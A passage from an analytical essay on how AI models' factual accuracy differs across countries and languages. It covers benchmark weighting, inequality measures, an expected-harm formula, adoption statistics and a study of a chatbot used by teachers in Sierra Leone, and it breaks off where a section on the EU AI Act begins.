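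Even simple software can misread a model's replies. Moayeri and colleagues used a program to extract the number from each reply. It was right in 98.7% of a random sample, but in only 93.7% of cases with very large apparent errors, so about one in 16 of those errors was a misreading. When they repeated the analysis with medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, the gaps were even wider.

### A short protocol

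The way a study scores abstentions can reverse its result. When Zhao and colleagues scored only the statements that models made, Claude 3 Haiku came first, although it had declined to describe 27% of the subjects. When they counted abstentions as failures, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first. The following procedure keeps false statements and abstentions separate.

1. Draw the same number of facts for each place, from registers or other lists that don't depend on online coverage. About 400 per place gives a margin of 5 points on each score.
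2. Match the questions by what a user needs the answer for. Have someone who knows each place remove those that make no sense there or that the name alone gives away.
3. Record every credible published answer with its source and year, and count the questions dropped for each place.
4. Use one language for all the places first, then repeat the test in local languages. Test recall from memory and web search separately.
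5. Tell the model that it may say it doesn't know, and ask each question several times.
6. Mark each reply as right, wrong, an abstention or unusable. Have people who know the place and its language recheck a sample of the marking for every place.
7. For each place, publish the share of questions in each category and the share of attempted answers that were wrong, all with margins of error.

Both figures in the last step are necessary. If a model gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions for Toronto, and 40 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 50 abstentions for Monywa, it makes the same number of false statements about each city. But 11% of its answers about Toronto are false, compared with 20% of its answers about Monywa.

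## What an average score conceals

Headline results for AI models seldom list places separately. They usually give aggregate accuracy, which is one score averaged over all the questions in a test. The alternative is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a test's results separately for each group, place or language. An aggregate score is a weighted sum of those separate results:

aggregate accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

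Each a is the model's accuracy on one group of questions, and each w is that group's weight. The weights add up to 1. A simple average over all the questions is also a choice of weights, because each group counts in proportion to the number of questions in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 78% of a test's questions are about North America, 2% are about Africa and 20% are about everywhere else. A model gets 80% of the North American questions right, 50% of the African ones and 70% of the rest. It scores 0.78 × 80 + 0.02 × 50 + 0.20 × 70 = 77.4% overall. If it got every African question wrong, it would still score 76.4%. Weighting each region by its approximate share of the world's population (7.5%, 19% and 73.5%) would give the model 67%, and getting every African question wrong would then lower its score by 9.5 points instead of one.

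### A test with mostly American questions

The invented test resembles *ListQA*, a real test from researchers at Amazon. *ListQA* has 9,045 questions in English whose answers are lists, such as the films that won a certain award between two dates. Its main score combines the share of the items a model lists that are correct with the share of all correct items that the model lists. The paper's country list gives these totals.

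| Region | Questions | Share of the test | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,049 | 77.9% | 4% |
| Europe | 739 | 8.2% | 9% |
| Asia | 653 | 7.2% | 59% |
| Africa | 285 | 3.2% | 19% |
| South America | 180 | 2.0% | 5% |
| Australia and the Pacific | 139 | 1.5% | under 1% |

All the North American questions come from the United States. Models consistently did worst on Africa and Asia. The paper charts the scores by continent without giving exact values, but the number of questions for each continent limits how much its score can affect the total. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score among models answering without thinking, at 36.5%. If Africa was one of its weaker regions too, the African questions contributed at most 1.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 could then have answered every African question wrong and still scored at least 35.3%, ahead of second-place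 Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%.

By the same arithmetic, a developer who improves a model by one point on the American questions raises its total score as much as one who improves it by 25 points on the African questions.

The African score is also an uneven average. South Africa and Egypt account for 240 of the 285 African questions, while Nigeria has three and the DR Congo none. A model could fail on most African countries and even its African score would drop only slightly. Hung acknowledges a similar problem in comparing the Global North and Global South as two blocks, and suggests grouping countries by income or smaller region instead.

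South America is an exception to the idea that poorer regions score worse. For most models it was the best region outside the United States, ahead of Europe. But two thirds of its 180 questions are about Brazil, and the annotators looked for popular subjects that had a Wikipedia table. The continental scores are also not adjusted for subject, and every model charted did best on travel and worst on lifestyle, so a different mix of subjects might explain some of South America's advantage. The researchers add that the test cannot separate how much the regional gaps reflect knowledge of a region from how much they reflect the amount of English text about it.

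The paper also tested nine models with the Wikipedia page behind each question. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%. Most of the original failures therefore came from facts the models lacked or failed to recall, not from trouble composing a list. But the paper does not break these gains down by region. An average of 84.7% could combine 86.2% outside Africa with 40% on Africa, so the experiment does not show whether having the right page closes the regional gap.

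Travel and lifestyle each supply only 5 to 6% of the questions. The researchers note that this makes the overall score stable, because the easiest and hardest subjects barely affect it. Yet they treat the small weight of Africa and Asia as a limitation, although the arithmetic is the same. A stable score is useful for ranking models, but this one is stable because it gives little weight to the questions on which performance is unusual.

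An average also hid a weak topic in Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.847 over all its references, the best of the models they compared, but scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Across its topics, the rank correlation between frequency and score was 0.02, so a reader with both summary figures still couldn't tell that the model had a weak topic.

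### Four ways to weight the same results

The next table applies four sets of weights to the invented results of 80%, 50% and 70%. The country weights use the 193 members of the United Nations, and North America includes Central America and the Caribbean. The usage weights are invented.

| Weights | North America | Africa | Elsewhere | Average | Average if every African answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
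| By question | 78% | 2% | 20% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| By use | 25% | 3% | 72% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| By population | 7.5% | 19% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| By country | 12% | 28% | 60% | 65.6% | 51.6% |

An average that counts every question equally measures performance on the test. It can show whether a new version of a model has improved on the same questions, but it predicts little else unless those questions resemble the ones people actually ask.

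An average that weights all countries equally estimates accuracy for a country picked at random. This suits an encyclopedia or an international agency that has to cover every country, though it counts Tuvalu as much as India. Weighting by population instead estimates accuracy for a person picked at random, if everyone asks equally often and only about their own region. This restores weight to large poor countries but gives very little to small ones. Papua New Guinea has little more than 0.1% of the world's people, so a model could be wrong about everything there and lose only about a tenth of a percentage point.

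Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put the choice between people and groups on a single scale. They studied languages, but the formula works equally well for countries:

w = nᵗ / (sum of nᵗ over all languages)

Here n is the number of speakers, and the exponent t (τ in the paper) runs from 0 to 1. A language with 100 million speakers gets 100 times the weight of one with a million when t is 1, ten times when t is 0.5, and the same weight when t is 0.

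The exponent affects which improvements look most valuable. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the priorities included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which existing technology already served fairly well. An intermediate weighting favoured large, badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, while one closer to equal weights favoured languages with very few speakers, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Facts about the models cannot determine which of these lists is right.

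Blasi and colleagues also counted languages without published results as receiving no benefit. An ordinary test average instead gives no weight to whatever the test does not cover. *ListQA*, for example, covers about 60 countries, but not Pakistan or Myanmar.

The argument for weighting by use is strong. A developer who wants to predict how often the average user will get a right answer next month should weight questions by how often users ask them. Population weights would give the wrong prediction, because people in rich countries use chatbots far more. Weighting by use also shows where improvements would most reduce the total number of false answers that today's users receive.

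But that prediction is not specific to any group of users. A hospital in Ghana that is choosing a chatbot needs the average for its own patients' questions, and the available models could rank differently on that average. How much people use a chatbot also depends partly on its quality. If Ghanaians try one, get wrong answers about Ghana and give up, their questions count for less and the average rises, although the model has not changed. The weights must also reflect the places people ask about. Counting users by country is a poor substitute, since a student in Lagos may ask mainly about British universities.

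*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) shows how weights can change a ranking, though it tested tools that guess Americans' race or ethnicity from their names, not models' knowledge of places. It used 17,998 names from a sample that deliberately included extra minority voters. The researchers then reweighted the same results to match the census. Each tool's accuracy on each group stayed the same, but overall scores changed by between −3.3 and +17.1 points. Rethnicity fell from sixth of 11 to last, and ethnicolr rose from ninth to fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first both times.

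### Measures of inequality

Any weighted average can hide a badly served group, so some researchers also report how unequal the results are. The common measures of inequality are easy to compute for three equally weighted regions with invented accuracies of 80%, 50% and 70%.

- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the scores, here 50%.
- The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, here 30 points.
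- The ratio is the lowest score divided by the highest, here 0.63.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The mean is 66.7 and the standard deviation 12.5, which gives 0.19.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every pair of groups. It is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one group out of many has all the accuracy.

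The formula for the Gini coefficient is:

G = (sum of |aᵢ − aⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²μ)

Here n is the number of groups and μ is the mean. The three pairs differ by 30, 20 and 10 points. The sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 120. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 66.7 = 1,200, which gives a Gini of 0.10.

Each measure can mislead, as four changes to the original scores show. The scores are in the order North America, Africa, elsewhere.

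| Change | Scores | Mean | Worst group | Gap | Ratio | Coefficient of variation | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 50, 70 | 66.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Better-served regions get worse | 60, 50, 60 | 56.7 | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Every score halves | 40, 25, 35 | 33.3 | 25 | 15 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Every score rises by 10 | 90, 60, 80 | 76.7 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
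| "Elsewhere" falls by 20 | 80, 50, 50 | 60.0 | 50 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

When accuracy falls in the better-served regions, the Gini drops from 0.10 to 0.04 and the gap, ratio and coefficient of variation all improve, even though nobody gets a better answer than before. This kind of equality may be morally objectionable, and it could also let a developer who reported only the Gini present a worse model as progress.

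When every score halves, the gap halves too, but the ratio, the coefficient of variation and the Gini do not change. Worst-group accuracy also falls, but it measures only the worst group. In the last row, the model becomes much less accurate about the region where nearly three quarters of the world's people live, yet worst-group accuracy stays at 50% and the gap and ratio do not change. With many small groups, the lowest score is also partly due to bad luck.

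In the fourth row, all three regions gain 10 points and the Gini coefficient of their accuracies falls slightly. But the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 10% for North America and only from 50% to 40% for Africa, so questions about Africa go from being 2.5 times as likely to get a wrong answer as questions about North America to four times as likely. The Gini of the error rates rises from 0.20 to 0.29. A report therefore has to state whether it measured inequality in right answers or in wrong ones. Error rates matter more for users who act on false answers.

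Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed using the Gini coefficient to compare a model's performance across languages. They worried that an average can rise just because a model has improved on the languages it already handled best. They chose the Gini partly because it stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number and falls when every score rises by the same amount. These two properties explain the third and fourth rows. They paired the Gini with a score weighted by the number of speakers, which would show if a model had become equally bad for everyone.

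Another property they list is that adding a language with a score of zero worsens the Gini, as it should. This matters a great deal for thinly documented places, because leaving out a badly served group improves the Gini. If the invented test had no African questions, its Gini would fall from 0.10 to 0.03 and its worst-group accuracy would rise from 50% to 70%. Two inequality figures are comparable only if they cover the same places.

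*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applied four of these measures, all but worst-group accuracy, to nine open models across 59 countries. It measured how closely the models' simulated answers to a values survey matched those of real people, not how often the models got facts right. The four measures largely agreed, so the contradictions in the invented cases may be less common in practice.

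The most accurate model did not have the most even scores across countries. GLM-4-9B had the highest mean accuracy, 0.739, with a coefficient of variation of 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B had the most even scores, with a coefficient of 0.029, but its mean was about 0.68, judging by the published figures. Most countries probably scored higher with GLM-4-9B, since even a country one standard deviation below its mean would score about 0.70, which is above ChatGLM3-6B's mean.

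Jian and colleagues warn that a uniformly poor model can look equal, so they report accuracy and equality separately. They also offer a combined score, the square root of average error times the coefficient of variation, where lower is better. ChatGLM3-6B scores best, at 0.096, compared with 0.113 for GLM-4-9B. But the combined score has the same problem. A model with exactly the same accuracy in every country has a coefficient of variation of zero, so it gets a perfect score of zero however inaccurate it is.

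No single index can replace the list of group scores. If there is room for only two numbers, the best choice is the mean and the worst group's accuracy, because they are the hardest pair to improve by making people worse off, provided the groups stay the same. A middle group's accuracy could still fall without lowering either number if gains elsewhere offset it.

### What developers and benchmarks publish

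Developers' reports give more detail about languages than about places. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that "output quality varies by language". Its table of contents lists two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, and a section on factual hallucinations, but has no heading for results by country. According to the summary, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. The similar scores could hide a real change for some places, because extra guessing produces more false answers where a model knows less.

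Multilingual tests often vary the language but not the subject matter. OpenAI's MMMLU, for example, has about 15,900 questions in each of 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, according to LLM Stats' *MMMLU Leaderboard*. The questions are professional translations of an existing English test. A high score in Yoruba is therefore good evidence that a model understands Yoruba but weak evidence that it knows anything about Nigeria. In *NaijaFacts*, the strongest models had nearly closed the language gap on questions about Britain but still did badly on questions about Nigeria.

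Headline tables often combine even different languages into one average. Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, which Kellogg (2025) reposted in *Bluesky Thread*, gives a single figure of 93.4% for Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages. With 100 equally weighted languages, a model could score 93.8% in 99 of them and 50% in the last, and still average 93.4%.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave a more useful breakdown, with scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test, in English and five African languages. In English, GPT-4o scored 94.8% and the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 93.9%, so a buyer who saw only those figures would have little reason to pay for the larger model. In Northern Sotho, they scored 70.0% and 37.4%. These models are obsolete, and the test measures language rather than knowledge of places, but the results show that models with similar English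 scores can differ widely in another language.

Factual benchmarks tend to divide their results by subject or task. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a FACTS score of 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, with separate results for recall from memory, search and questions about images. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes that test's 1,000 questions by topic and type of answer. Geography makes up 11% of them, but readers cannot tell from that label which countries the questions concern. Country scores would not help much, since 1,000 questions spread evenly over 193 countries would leave about five for each, but scores for a few large regions would be feasible.

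According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 had the best net score on Artificial Analysis' test but ranked only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. A deployer whose users ask mostly about thinly covered places would care more about that ranking than about the net score.

Most tests that cover both place and language come from academic researchers. The test by Tanwar and colleagues has 49,280 questions, enough to compare a country's results across languages and with those of other countries. Such tests are expensive to build. Labelling the questions in an existing test costs much less, and it lets other people weight the questions as they choose. *ListQA* includes the source page, subject and dates for every question, so a deployer in Egypt could compare models on the 120 Egyptian questions alone.

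## Who loses when the answer is wrong

A false answer does little damage if nobody believes it. A user who checks it loses a few minutes, while one who acts on it may lose a deposit or a vote. To estimate the loss from a reliability gap, the error rate has to be combined with three other quantities:

expected loss = N × e × u × h

N is the number of questions a group asks, e is the share of answers that are false, u is the chance that a false answer goes unnoticed, and h is the average harm when someone believes a false answer.

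Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each ask 1,000 questions. The first group gets false answers 5% of the time and catches 80% of them, so it believes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 false answers. The second gets false answers 20% of the time and catches 40% of them, so it believes 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 120. The second group gets four times as many false answers but believes twelve times as many, because it is also three times as likely to miss each one.

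The two disadvantages probably often go together. Thin online coverage makes a model more likely to be wrong about Monywa's hospital, and it also leaves the user with fewer pages to check the answer against. This is an inference, because researchers have measured many times how often models are wrong, but measuring how often users miss the errors requires watching what people do with the answers. The country comparisons from *WorldBench* to *NaijaFacts* did not do that.

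The formula also multiplies averages, so it is exact only if harmful errors are as easy to miss as harmless ones. If people check medicine doses more carefully than sports results, the real loss is smaller than the formula's result. The formula leaves out the time people spend checking and the correct answers they reject.

### People who ask about their own area

Surveys in Czechia, the UK and California suggest that people increasingly take personal legal problems to chatbots, according to Curran and colleagues. Chatbots are cheap and respond to the details of a person's situation. But the researchers warn that plausible false information could widen the gap in access to justice by hurting the people who most need help.

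Two replies from the tests show how much the harm from an error can vary. Asked about a tenant in Los Angeles, a model correctly stated that the landlord had 21 days to return the deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. A tenant who relied on that reply would probably lose nothing. Asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before trial, a model said that a section of a New South Wales act lets the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders who ask the Supreme Court to review the cancellation of their parole. A reader without legal training would have to look up the act to find the mistake.

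Serious errors were also more unevenly distributed than errors in general. The overall hallucination rate was 1.4 times as high for Sydney as for Los Angeles, but the rate of major hallucinations was 1.9 times as high (46% of replies against 24%). An error rate that counts a wrong subsection the same as a wrong law therefore understates the difference in likely harm.

Curran and colleagues also found that the more often a model repeated the same reply to a question, the less likely that reply was to contain a hallucination. A tenant who asks the same question three times and gets answers citing three different laws has good reason to distrust all of them. But few people are likely to ask more than once, and a model can also repeat a false answer.

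Voters may not notice an error in election information until it is too late to act. ISD found that chatbots' Spanish answers about American state elections were more often wrong or incomplete than their English ones. An answer that leaves out the registration deadline can look complete, and a voter who misses the deadline may have to wait for the next election.

Health answers depend on place mainly for practical details, such as which clinic is open at night or which vaccines the national programme provides. The health questions in *NaijaFacts* are about survey statistics, so the models' poor scores on them are weak evidence of what they would tell patients. The legal and election studies are closer to what people need to know, but neither followed anyone who acted on an answer. They establish that residents are at risk, but not how many deposits or votes were lost.

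### Outsiders and people who never asked

Travellers, aid workers, officials and investors also ask chatbots about places, often ones they have never visited. Residents may spot errors that these outsiders miss. Someone who lives in Monywa may know that a local hospital is older than the chatbot says, or can ask a neighbour.

Suppose residents of Monywa ask 900 questions about the city and outsiders ask 100, and 20% of the answers each group gets are false. Suppose also that residents catch 70% of the errors they receive and outsiders catch 10%.

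| Group | Questions | False answers | Believed errors | Believed errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900 | 180 | 54 | 6 |
| Outsiders | 100 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Residents of a place and outsiders get equally poor answers about it, but an outsider is three times as likely to be misled by a given wrong answer. Residents still account for three quarters of the cases in which someone believes a wrong answer, because they ask about the place far more often.

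The residents' advantage may be smaller than in this example, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. A lifelong resident of Sydney is no better than a visitor at spotting a false summary of the tenancy act. Local knowledge helps most with things people can see or hear about, such as a closed road, and least with laws and statistics.

An outsider's mistake can also harm people who never used the chatbot. If an aid worker underestimates the number of children in a district and orders too little vaccine, some children go without. The questions in *NaijaFacts* are close to what an aid worker might ask, and even the strongest models answered fewer than a third of the Nigerian questions correctly. An aid worker with web search might well find the survey report with the figures, but would have to know that the model's figure needs checking.

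A place can also lose trade, visitors or investment because of false answers about it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that a town's only hotel has closed, the owner, who is best able to spot the error, never sees the answer and only notices that fewer guests arrive. If a newspaper made the same mistake, the owner could read the report and ask for a correction. Some false answers favour a place, for instance by overstating how safe its roads are, but then the traveller bears the loss.

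If someone publishes the false answer, it may also enter later search results and training data. People who had no part in producing it, such as Wikipedia editors, fact-checkers and staff in local offices, then have to correct it. Suppose half of the 120 people who believed an error in the first example call or visit a clinic because of it, and each takes ten minutes of a receptionist's time. That is ten hours of work, which no measure of the model's accuracy would include.

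Such volunteers and staff are probably fewest where models make the most mistakes. Africa has about 10% of Wikipedia's articles but only 2% of its editors, so if editors looked after only their own continent's articles, each editor in Africa would have about five times as many as an editor elsewhere. Their work also benefits many people who never thank them. For example, the models that Coelho and colleagues tested judged almost every statement correctly when given the articles that settled it, including AFP's fact-checks. AFP paid for those investigations, but anyone who uses such a model benefits from them.

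### How many people are exposed

The number of people at risk depends on how many use AI in places that models are often wrong about. *TiEBe* found only a weak relationship between accuracy and a country's population, so some populous countries are badly served too.

Estimates of AI use vary widely. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The rates rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, with 18.8% for the world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's rate remained about 1.8 times the South's.

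The three figures for the second quarter also imply that roughly two in three users of generative AI live in the Global South. For the world average to be 18.8%, the South must have about 79% of the working-age population. Its share of users is then 0.79 × 16.2 / 18.8, or about 68%.

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), estimates visits to the 60 most popular AI tools from website traffic. In April 2025, high-income countries accounted for nearly 60% of the visits. ChatGPT reached 24% of internet users in those countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones.

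The two studies probably differ because they counted different tools and grouped countries differently. Microsoft counts all generative AI products, whereas the traffic data cover China poorly and miss AI that companies build into other services. Liu and colleagues also report how fast the number of ChatGPT users grew in each income group and how much each group contributed to the total increase. Those figures imply that high-income countries also had about 59% of the users, so more frequent visits by people in those countries do not fully explain the difference.

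Microsoft's estimates have their own weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they come largely from Windows users, with adjustments for mobile phones and for how many people own computers. These adjustments matter most in poor countries, where few people have a computer. But exposure is large even by the lower estimate. Liu and colleagues' growth figures imply that more than 200 million people outside high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025.

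The table combines their data on visits with the earlier example, in which people believed a false answer to 1% of questions in the well-served group and 12% in the badly served one. It assumes one question per visit.

| Country income | Monthly visits per 1,000 internet users | Believed errors at 1% | Believed errors at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,900 | 19 | 228 |
| Upper-middle | 500 | 5 | 60 |
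| Lower-middle | 400 | 4 | 48 |
| Low | 80 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

If the risk per question of believing an error were 1% in high-income countries and 12% everywhere else, internet users in middle-income countries would believe two to three times as many errors as those in high-income countries. Users in low-income countries would believe only half as many as those in high-income countries, because they hardly use AI. Their risk would have to reach about 24% to match the high-income total. Although these percentages are hypothetical, the calculation uses real visit counts, which suggest that the largest losses today are in middle-income countries, where many people use AI and models are still often wrong.

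Who loses also depends on whether people ask questions whose answers vary by place. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, and was more common in poorer ones (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure use and personal care, which includes health, were more common in richer countries (0.69 and 0.52).

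A question about photosynthesis has the same answer in Lagos and London, and models answer it reliably. Because schoolwork makes up a large share of use, thin coverage does less harm in poor countries, at least among these early users. Pupils also have teachers who may catch a mistake, although both the pupil and the model may get a question about local history wrong.

Low use can be a sign of poor answers. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that countries where low-resource languages predominate have adoption rates 20% lower than their wealth, demographics and internet access would predict. They found that people in Asia and Africa used English more than the share of English speakers there would suggest, especially where models handled the local language badly. People who can't write English don't have that option. The expected-loss formula counts no loss for a person who stops asking,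 even though that person also misses out on correct answers.

When a model improves in a language, more people may use it and be exposed to its false answers. South Korea's rate of AI use rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links earlier growth there to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, though the evidence is mainly timing and Microsoft sells AI products. If better Yoruba had a similar effect in Nigeria, many more people would ask a model that still knew little about Nigeria. Suppose the share of false answers fell from 20% to 15% while the number of questions doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. False answers would rise from 200 to 300, while right answers would rise from 800 to 1,700.

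### Paying more for the same answer

Some users can get an equally accurate answer only if the model does more work. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking seven open models for the output per person of 148 countries in 112 currencies, and for food prices and distances between cities in various units. Converting a figure from dollars to Eritrean nakfa doesn't change the fact, so a model that can give it in one currency should be able to give it in the other.

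Each answer's score is 100 minus its percentage error, with errors above 100% counted as 100%. The next table gives the average scores for currencies. Large models are those with at least 70 billion parameters.

| Question | Large models | Small models | Extra cost (large models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In US dollars, number only | 75 | 53 | none |
| In another currency, number only | 21 | 12 | none |
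| In another currency, explanation first | 75 | 30 | 302% |
| In another currency, in separate steps | 75 | 37 | 189% |

The large models could therefore do as well in other currencies as in dollars, but only if they worked through the conversion. They usually recalled the figure in dollars, then an exchange rate, and multiplied the two. Providers charge by the token, so longer answers cost more. An extra 302% makes the answer about four times as expensive, although one passage in the paper has the cost rising "to 300%", which would be three times. For weights and distances, the extra cost was 180 to 210%. The small models remained far less accurate whichever method they used, so paying for more computation did not close the gap for them.

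Without an explanation, the large models scored 43 on the currencies of high-income countries, which the paper describes as "34% better" than for low-income countries. That probably means 34 points, since the average over all currencies except the dollar was only 21. Asking in the local language did not help. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower on questions about Korean won asked in Korean than on questions about dollars.

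Bui and colleagues conclude that the extra cost falls hardest on people in the least developed countries. Direct answers were least accurate for the currencies of poor countries, so people there have the most to gain from the longer method. This is stronger evidence than the cost figures, which do not establish the conclusion alone because a German who asks in euros also needs a conversion. Outsiders can also get worse answers. In countries that sell food by the kilogram, Llama 3.3 70B's score for food prices fell from 57 to 29 when the question asked for the price per pound, as an American visitor might.

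This extra cost may be smaller in current chatbots. Many now think before answering questions in dollars too, which narrows the difference, and a chatbot with a calculator and a current exchange rate would not need to remember the rate or do the arithmetic itself. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that such tools work better.

Language can separately raise the price of using a model, because the same sentence usually takes more tokens in a language that is rare in the training data. If a Burmese question and its answer need three times as many tokens as the English versions (an invented figure), a deployer who pays by the token pays three times as much to serve the Burmese user. A user with a fixed token allowance reaches the limit after a third as many questions. Bui and colleagues expect this to add to the costs they found, but they ran their main tests in English and did not measure it.

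### When the other sources are worse

The harm a chatbot's false answer does depends on what the person would otherwise have believed or done. Relying on a mediocre chatbot may leave someone with a good library, a fast connection and a lawyer worse off, but it may help someone who has none of these.

The best evidence for this comes from Sierra Leone, where only 8% of secondary schools had internet access in 2020. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers and head teachers who could question an AI model through WhatsApp, which most of them already used every day. Over 17 months, the participants sent 40,350 messages. About 69% of their conversations were requests for facts or explanations, and 11% were about planning lessons or assessing pupils.

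The teachers used the chatbot more than web search. On average, 53% used it at least once every 30 days, while 25% of those surveyed said they searched the web for teaching at least monthly. The first figure comes from the chatbot's records. The second comes from the teachers' own reports after they had received the chatbot, which may have replaced some of their searches. The share of teachers active on the chatbot fell from about 70% in their first month to about 25% in the seventeenth.

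The researchers then sent a sample of the questions to Google's Sierra Leonean site, as if from a cheap phone in Freetown, and compared the chatbot's answers with the first five web pages in the results.

| | Chatbot answer | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 words | 3,311 words |
| Average data needed | 0.80 kilobytes | 2,499 kilobytes |
| Cost per thousand | $0.30 | $2.41 |
| Rated as containing inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

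The chatbot cost about an eighth as much as web pages, even counting its computing as well as mobile data. The data alone cost less than a tenth of a cent per thousand answers, so a teacher pays almost nothing if someone else covers the computing. The chatbot's price advantage is recent. A thousand answers cost $30.70 in early 2022 and $2.38 in 2023, which is about the same as a thousand web pages.

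Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world. Each rated responses to ten questions without knowing whether a response came from the chatbot or a web page. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's answers scored 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 higher for helpfulness. The researchers also confirmed at least three hallucinations in a sample of 100 chatbot answers, including a claim that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, answered all three questions correctly.

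If a teacher never notices the chatbot's mistakes, 10% of its answers will mislead them. To be misled no more often by web pages, the teacher would have to catch at least 68% of the errors in those pages. Some people may manage that by comparing several pages, but it is hard on a small screen with an expensive connection.

However, the test put web search at a disadvantage compared with ordinary use. Each rater saw the text of one page, picked at random from the first five results, while a person searching would choose among them. Some raters also marked pages as inaccurate for being irrelevant or incomplete, such as a page about "affect" returned for a question about "effect". The true difference in false statements is therefore probably smaller than 21 points.

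The chatbot may also make errors harder to notice. When asked why they sometimes used it instead of web search, 72% of the surveyed teachers said it was more trustworthy. Their trust may have been justified for their usual questions, but it could make them less careful with unusual ones. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a single definitive answer can mislead people who have no other source to check it against.

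The study is also weak evidence about the reliability gap between places. Before the ratings, the researchers dropped three questions that named people, places or organisations in Sierra Leone, to protect confidentiality. These were three of about 110 sampled questions, so teachers seem to have rarely asked questions of this kind, though a question can be local without naming anything. A rater in another country would also probably miss a false statement about a Sierra Leonean school rule. The low error rate applies to general knowledge, which models learn from text written all over the world.

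For 74% of the questions, at least one of the five web pages contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer. The chatbot made existing information cheaper and easier to read. It could not supply local facts that nobody had published, and only 2.2% of the pages came from Sierra Leonean web addresses. Björkegren and colleagues argue that AI can still make more of scarce material than a search engine can, by combining and adapting pieces of it. That is useful for a lesson plan or a story set in Sierra Leone, but combining related text to work out when a hospital opened amounts to guessing.

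The result is also limited to English, the only language the chatbot worked in and one that 95% of the surveyed teachers said was a main language at home. If a local language needed three times as many tokens, and working step by step made each answer four times as expensive, a thousand answers would cost as much as $3.60 instead of $0.30, which is more than the web pages cost. Falling prices could soon make the chatbot cheaper than the web pages again, but they would not make its answers more accurate.

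Nobody measured whether pupils learned more, or whether teachers passed errors on to them. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya in which a similar chatbot for entrepreneurs had mixed effects and helped the better-performing businesses more. In Sierra Leone, the few teachers with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. If educated users also catch more errors, an imperfect assistant may help most people a little while the least educated bear most of the losses.

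The case for such an assistant is therefore strongest where models know the subject well but people can't afford to look it up, as when a teacher in Sierra Leone asks about grammar. It is much weaker for a tenant in Sydney, who can read the tenancy act free online and whose chatbot will probably summarise it wrongly. At night in Monywa, the chatbot may be the only source that answers a question about the hospital, but a phone call the next morning would be more reliable.

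## What developers and deployers owe

A tenant in Sydney who loses a deposit because a chatbot misdescribed the tenancy act might try to recover the money from the developer, which trained the model, or from the deployer, which offers it to users. Current law gives the tenant little help. Several laws require AI companies to get facts right, but only in certain uses of AI, in statements about identifiable people, or in a company's descriptions of its own products and terms.

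### The accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act

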